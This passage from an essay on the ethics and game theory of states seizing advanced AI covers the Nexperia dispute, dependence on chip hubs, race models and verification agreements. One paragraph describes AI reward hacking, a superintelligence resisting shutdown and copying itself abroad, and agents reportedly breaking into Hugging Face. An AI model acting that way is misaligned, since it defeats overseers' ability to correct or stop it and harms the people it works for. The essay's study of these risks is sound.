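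The court's measures stayed in force after the minister's order lapsed, and Nexperia split in practice. The headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese units stopped following its instructions. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia no longer controlled five Chinese subsidiaries. In the first half of 2026, Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 per cent to 1.5 billion yuan, and it lost 406 million yuan, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

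The owners and managers then fought in the courts of both countries. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) describes the court-appointed managers' plan to let Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors took a majority of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. It was already suing Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, and a Chinese court had frozen assets worth about 2.1 billion. In Amsterdam, Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and others. On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or risk penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

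Meanwhile, each half of Nexperia was becoming less dependent on the other. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $389 million, up 9.3 per cent on the previous quarter but still about a quarter below the 2025 quarterly average. In *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), the head of Nexperia China says the unit reached mass production on larger 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after losing its Dutch wafers. The article appeared in the state newspaper China Daily, and outsiders should treat the claim with some caution. But *One Nexperia, two supply chains* (Li, 2026) also describes the Chinese unit as speeding up its separation from the European factories.

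Nexperia is therefore good evidence against Success in the short run, because a government that took control of one link in the supply chain lost the use of another. The evidence is weaker over a longer period, because both sides survived breaking their mutual dependence, though doing so was expensive. However, they were making simple chips, and replacing TSMC or ASML would take far longer than a year.

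### Allies, clients and hosts

Many states that matter to AI are only partly free to refuse a stronger state. Some are allies that rely on a patron's army, some are clients that could hardly survive without it, and some host foreign companies' data centres. A's ministers may feel that the AI capability in such countries is already partly theirs.

States that depend on one another's supplies and territory can often get much of what they want without seizing anything. American export rules cover some foreign products if their makers used American technology, and the light source in ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines comes from San Diego. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship these machines to China, but the company and its profits have stayed in Dutch hands.

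The Nexperia case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an ally has chosen freely. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist. According to court records released in October 2025, American officials told Dutch officials in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. Both accounts could be true, since a government that relies on a patron may sincerely decide to do what the patron would have asked.

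A client state's consent is even weaker evidence. Suppose the client values its chip plants at 10 and its patron's protection at 100. If the patron credibly threatens to withdraw that protection, the client will hand over the plants without compensation. Its consent shows only that it values the protection more than the plants, which was already known.

That signature would probably be legally valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some governments wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration.

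Cuba's experience suggests a stricter moral test. In 1901 the United States said it would end its military occupation only if Cuba accepted an American right to intervene and promised land for naval bases. Cuban delegates resisted, then gave in. The resulting lease on Guantánamo Bay lasts until both governments agree to end it or the United States leaves. Cuba has objected to the lease for more than sixty years without effect.

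Consent counts for more if the client could have refused without losing anything it was already owed, and if a later government can end the arrangement. It should also come from the people who will bear the consequences. Beitz argues that a state's interests matter morally only because of the rights and interests of persons, so a deal that benefits a client's rulers and leaves its citizens helpless wouldn't satisfy him. A later government probably couldn't end a transfer of superintelligence, because once the patron had a decisive strategic advantage, the client state could no longer withdraw its consent.

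The patron's best argument is that the client can't protect its own plants from B. That is a reason to help defend them, but it doesn't give the patron a right to own them. Clients also sometimes refuse a patron's demands. In September 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that America and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and Taiwan's chief negotiator said Taiwan would not agree. Taiwan could refuse partly because America depends on TSMC.

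States that host foreign data centers have a different kind of power, because they control the land and electricity. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, mainly for American companies. Those companies control the models, and the US government controls the supply of new chips. If the Emirates seized the campus, the machines inside might soon be locked or out of date. If American troops seized it without permission, the United States would be using force on the territory of a friendly country that had not threatened anyone.

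States that host data centres also take on some of the danger of other states' conflicts. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

### When dependence becomes a weapon

Beitz knew that a state could use another's dependence against it, and gave the example of traders who withhold oil. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman develop the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks often run through a few hubs, such as the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. A state with legal power over a hub can use the hub to watch others or cut them off. So dependence doesn't make states equal, and the state that holds the hub may hardly feel dependent.

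TSMC and ASML are hubs of this kind, which complicates Brooks's argument. A conqueror might get little from running a captured chip plant but gain a great deal of power from deciding who else could use it.

Two states that control different hubs can restrain each other. In October 2025 China announced that companies abroad would need its permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. By early November, after he and Xi had met, each government had suspended its latest measures for a year. Each had found, without any fighting, that the other could do it serious damage.

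That peace depends on each side expecting the trade to continue. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence calms a state that expects good trade in future but alarms one that expects to lose it. Suppose continued trade is worth 6 to B, a cut-off would cost it 4, and it values war at 1. If q is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth

6q − 4(1 − q),

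so B prefers peace when q is above one half. Now double B's dependence, so that trade is worth 12 and a cut-off costs 8. When q is 90 per cent, the value of peace rises from 5 to 10. When q is 30 per cent, it falls from −1 to −2. More trade makes B more peaceful in the first case and more desperate in the second.

Copeland's best-known case is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Washington froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. The navy had reserves for perhaps two years at most, which gave Japan's leaders a deadline. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The case does not fit the theory neatly, because Japan was already expanding by force before the embargo. It had been fighting in China for four years, and the freeze was a response to its move into southern Indochina.

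An embargo on chips is, on the whole, safer than a raid. But if B believed that the embargo would be permanent and would leave it at A's mercy, B too would have a reason to act before it was too late. China's response since the United States sharply tightened its chip controls in October 2022 is moderately reassuring. China has imposed controls of its own and spent heavily on domestic chips, but it has not gone to war over the American controls. An embargo would be less provocative if A said what B could do to end it.

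### Buying independence

Governments try to reduce their dependence on others once they recognize it. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In 2025 the American government took stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare earth producer MP Materials. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

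A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that giving each region a complete supply chain of its own would cost at least $1 trillion up front and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. A government that believed its survival was at stake might still pay that. Each step towards independence would make its state more like one of Hobbes's landholders, and so make the old argument for seizure somewhat stronger again.

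The transition to independence from suppliers may be more dangerous than independence. Suppose B would gain 15 by seizing something from A but lose 30 by breaking with its suppliers. As B builds its own industry, that loss shrinks by 6 a year. After two years it is 18, which is still enough to deter B, but after three it is 12, which is not enough on its own. A can foresee this, so it may be tempted to act while a cut-off would still hurt B. This is another version of Fearon's commitment problem, in which A is losing leverage rather than military strength.

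Advanced AI could shorten the transition. ASML needed about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet light into a commercial machine. If B's system could do the same research in months, B's need for foreign suppliers would restrain it until the system worked, but perhaps not for long afterwards. B would still have to build the machines, train people or robots to run them and fix the defects, and nobody knows how long that would take.

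B's promises are therefore worth most while B still needs its suppliers, so A's ministers have a reason to bargain before the system is finished. They could also protect A without aiming for complete independence. If A and B each kept several months' stock of essential parts, and a second source for those whose supply is most easily disrupted, neither would have to panic at the first sign of an embargo, and both would still have much to lose by attacking the other.

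## States whose choices and dangers are linked

Suppose states A and B each built a complete chip industry and stopped trading with each other. Neither could restrain the other with an embargo, and they would come close to the independence that Beitz says real states lack, at least in their supplies. But an AI system that escaped control in one country could still harm both. The two governments might also reach the same decision because they faced the same problem and thought about it in similar ways.

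### A danger on both sides of the border

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is doing things they didn't intend. Developers train these systems by rewarding results, and a capable system may earn the reward in ways its developers never wanted. Rendall and colleagues think some systems already knowingly break rules to do this, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could hardly achieve its goal once off. It might copy itself onto computers in many countries. It could ruin both A and B by taking resources they needed, even if it wasn't hostile to either.

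Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should also expect the race to be disastrous. Those reasons assume that whoever gets superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They grant both assumptions and derive three dangers from them.

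One danger is war. If state B can see that state A's AI project will leave B at A's mercy, B has a strong reason to attack. B might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing. A could try to hide the project, but a project so large would be hard to hide. Or B might hold off because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and neither side could slow down for safety without risking losing it.

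Another danger is loss of control. A system that could overpower every foreign army could presumably overpower its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman also think that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Fast progress would leave little time to check whether methods of control still worked.

The remaining danger, which a secret national project also raises, is that the few people in command of the system could seize power at home.

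These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. But they also give an example in which a government builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is about to finish its system and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome as bad as human extinction, so it builds. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar choice during the Second World War, when he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk an atomic test that might end humanity. A government that shared his ranking would accept a much larger chance of subjection before it took any chance of extinction.

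### How large must the danger be?

Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier discussion of the security dilemma, each seizure also lowers both sides' payoffs by h, because it makes a disaster more likely for everyone. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −h, 5 − h |
| A seizes | 5 − h, −h | 1 − 2h, 1 − 2h |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by also holding back and 5 − h by seizing. If B seizes, A gets −h by holding back and 1 − 2h by seizing. In both cases, A does better by seizing when h is below 1 and by holding back when h is above 1, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do.

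When h is above 1, this result is better for restraint than the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, because A holds back even if it is sure that B won't. This depends on a second seizure adding as much danger as the first. Suppose instead that the total danger is h whether one state seizes or both do. Once B has seized, A faces h whatever it does, and it gains 1 by seizing too. The game is then a trust dilemma when h is above 1. If the second seizure adds half as much danger as the first, the game is a trust dilemma when h is between 1 and 2, and holding back is always best when h is above 2.

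The difference matters to A's ministers because of the Dominance premise. If the first superintelligence could prevent or defeat any later one, a second project would add little danger, and A would need to trust B to hold back safely. If the first holder couldn't dominate, a second project would add to the danger for everyone, but A would have less reason to fear B's system.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, puts the threshold in terms of probability. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, D the harm of a catastrophe, and q the chance of one. If mutual restraint is worth nothing, building alone is better than restraint when

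(1 − q)W > qD, which means when q < W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because A is comparing a world where it alone builds with one where nobody does. That harm does affect how much A must trust B. A commenter on the essay pointed out that rulers may put a very high value on winning, because superintelligence might let them live far longer, and that would raise the threshold.

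The two states may not be equally close to winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

If the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and luck plays only a small part in who wins, the model's formulas imply that racing is best for both when C is below about 1.6. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

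This changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both race or both pause. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a leader that has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. In the opening case A is the laggard, so if B slowed down for everyone's safety, A's ministers would be tempted to take advantage.

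The exact thresholds deserve little weight, since the 15 per cent is a rough estimate from surveys of experts and the model has only two players who choose once. The model also assumes that both states know the true cost of a catastrophe. In the simpler table above, suppose A correctly believes that h is 2 while B believes that it is 0.5. B then seizes and A holds back, which leaves A with −2 and B with 3. Both would have had 4 if B had understood the danger. Abraham and colleagues likewise expect governments to keep accelerating until common knowledge of the risks allows them to coordinate.

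Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite warnings from leading researchers, polls, and the safety institutes that several countries founded after a 2023 summit in Britain. But founding a safety institute doesn't show that a government would give up a lead, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would stay under control.

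### The careful state's reply

A's ministers could accept all of this and still argue for seizure. They could say that a seizure makes the world safer if B is careless and A is careful.

Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while A would have a 10 per cent chance with the same system. If A captures the system and stops B's work, the danger falls by 20 percentage points for everyone, including B's own people. In the table, h would be negative, making seizure look more attractive. But if A only copies the weights and B carries on, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent. If A disables B's system and stops its own programme, neither project can cause a disaster for as long as the halt lasts, so denial still reduces the danger more than seizure does.

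They would answer that a halt can't last, and that someone careful must get there first. Aschenbrenner made this argument for the United States, which he wanted to have a "healthy lead" so that it could give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes America could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack and would then choose to use its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war also implies that a lead large enough to allow more time for safety is large enough to frighten B. A's position is worse than the one Aschenbrenner imagined, because A is behind and would be taking over a system that its engineers had not built.

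A is also judging its own carefulness, and without an outside check B's ministers can say that they are the careful ones. Suppose five governments could each seize or finish such a system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it could do so safely. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most overconfident one decides for everybody. A's ministers could answer some of this doubt by letting outsiders compare A's safety work with B's and promising to accept the result.

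### An argument that B can use too

B's government can make nearly every argument that A's government makes. People draw three different conclusions from this, and they are not equally convincing.

If fear gives state A moral permission to seize advanced AI, it gives state B the same permission, an argument Luban and Rodin made against preventive war. The argument doesn't require any prediction about B, because A's principle would apply to B even if B had never heard of it. But consistency alone doesn't forbid seizure, since Hobbes's position is consistent and permits everyone to attack.

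The causal conclusion is that B will see A's policy and respond to it. Kant's publicity test relies partly on this. It is a claim about what would happen, and ordinary game theory can handle it. But B's ability to respond doesn't by itself make restraint worthwhile for A. A does better by seizing if h is left out of the table, A moves first, B sees the move, and the game ends after B's reply. If A holds back, B seizes to get 5 instead of 4, and A gets 0. If A seizes, B does too, and each gets 1. B's response makes restraint worthwhile only if A can respond in turn, so that B would lose something by taking advantage of A's restraint.

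The third conclusion is that A's choice is evidence of B's, even if B never learns what A did. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for this in *Scientific American* in 1983. He thought two perfectly rational players in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same choice, just as two good mathematicians working on the same sum in separate rooms will get the same answer. If their choices must match, they can only both get 4 or both get 1, so each should hold back. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. He tried it out by asking twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by post, each making a single choice that applied against all the others, and fourteen of them defected.

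Governments don't match each other perfectly, so let r be the chance that B chooses as A does. If A holds back, it gets 4 when B matches it and 0 when B doesn't, which is worth 4r. If A seizes, it gets 1 when B matches it and 5 when B doesn't, which is worth r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Holding back is better when

4r > 5 − 4r, which means when r is above 0.625.

A shared danger lowers this figure. Suppose each seizure also reduces both sides' payoffs by 0.5. That loss alone is too small to make restraint the best choice, but with it, r only needs to be above about 0.56.

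A high rate of agreement between two governments doesn't show that r is high in the sense this calculation requires. Suppose A and B have made the same choice in nine crises out of ten because both nearly always seize. A would learn almost nothing about B from its own decision to hold back, and B would probably still seize. For these payoffs, the chance that B holds back has to be at least 25 percentage points higher when A holds back than when A seizes, which is a lot to expect of two governments that don't communicate.

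Many decision theorists object to the whole method. They argue that A's choice has no causal effect on B's, so A should treat B's choice as fixed. A then gets 1 more by seizing than by holding back, whatever B has decided. Suppose a gene caused both a taste for chewing gum and a disease. Chewing gum would be a sign of the disease, but giving up gum wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, A's restraint might be evidence of B's restraint without making B any more restrained. Causal decision theory makes this objection precise. Under its rival, evidential decision theory, A should count that evidence when choosing.

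Hofstadter's defenders can point to a case where the objection seems weaker. Two computers running the same program on the same input produce the same output, although neither affects the other. Someone deciding what the program should do would be foolish to assume that one copy could seize while the other held back. But that person would be choosing for both copies, whereas A's ministers choose only for A.

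A and B are also very different from two copies of a program. B is ahead, so it is deciding whether to finish its own system, while A is deciding whether to seize B's system. Their ministers have different intelligence reports, voters and rules for making decisions. Governments that fear each other also tend to see the other side as unlike themselves, so they might not act on a real similarity even if one existed.

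A and B might decide more similarly if both governments took advice from AI systems. Chinese developers already train some models on the answers of American ones, and closely related models might give both governments similar advice, whether to hold back or to seize. But one government might follow the advice while the other ignored it. For now, A shouldn't rely on superrationality for its safety. It has better reasons to consider how B will react, and it can influence that reaction through an agreement.

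### What an agreement could do

The simplest agreement is conditional restraint, in which A holds back for as long as B does. B can adopt the same policy, so A claims no special right, and B knows that it will lose A's restraint if it cheats. Katzke and Futerman argue that in a trust dilemma, one state's credible promise to do this is enough to persuade the other to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, B also has to believe that A could respond in time. If d is the chance that A discovers B's cheating and responds before B gains anything, cheating is worth 5 − 4d to B and keeping the agreement is worth 4, so B should keep it when d is above 25 per cent.

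Timing is the weak point, as it was in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, because A's threat to respond loses force as B's system nears completion. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Computer programs that can read each other's code can solve this problem even in a single-round game, because each can check that the other will cooperate if it does. A cabinet has no equivalent code that would show a rival its future decisions.

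Governments that can't bind themselves to hold back can still let each other check whether they are doing so, and Katzke and Futerman think this verification could work without being perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too.

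That low figure depends on treating the victim's fate as only slightly worse than a mutual race, but A's ministers fear permanent subjection. If the victim gets −50 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 86 per cent sure that B will not race. A government that believed the Dominance premise would therefore need far better verification than Katzke and Futerman's payoffs suggest. Verification could still change its decision. In their example of the United States and China, inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would make the American government prefer to stop.

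Inspections also carry a risk, because the more an inspector sees, the more secrets he can learn. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason that arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspections work best when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They suggest keeping training centres separate from the computers that armies use, so that inspectors learn less about anything else. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

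They seem too optimistic about telling the projects apart. Companies develop better AI by improving the systems they already sell, so the data centre that trains next year's chatbot may also train a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so verification is most promising as a way to gain some years before then.

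*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes using that time to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether a halt was necessary. The paper rates the risk of war as low if countries go on to halt together and high if America races for control alone. It also concedes that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and might have to last for decades. Others, including Aschenbrenner, doubt that governments would ever agree to one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

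A and B could go further and build superintelligence together. If their engineers worked in the same buildings on the same system, each government would know how much progress the other had made, at least inside the project, and neither would have to rush. The governments would also decide together how much risk to take, which makes sense if both would suffer from a mistake.

Once a joint project had a working system, though, A and B would each fear that the other might copy the weights, expel its partner's staff and continue alone. They could require both governments' approval for every use of the system, but the government whose territory held the computers might be able to override this requirement. If A and B stayed united, they would together hold a monopoly, and every other country would have the same complaint about them that A had about B.

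Rendall and colleagues therefore make a more modest proposal that the United States and China research AI safety together, because whichever state reached superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. Neither state would have to trust the other with a finished system, and the research could succeed even if negotiations on everything else failed.

But safety research could weaken the reason for restraint. In the first table, suppose h is 1.2, so both states hold back and get 4 each. If their joint research lowers h to 0.8, seizing becomes the best choice for both, and each ends up with −0.6. Even if the research removed the danger entirely, both would seize and get 1. These numbers leave out the benefits of safe AI, and Rendall and colleagues could fairly reply that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is far better that they know how to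 control it. The two governments could guard against this by agreeing on a limit to development when they begin the research, and raising it only when inspectors from both sides are satisfied that it is safe.
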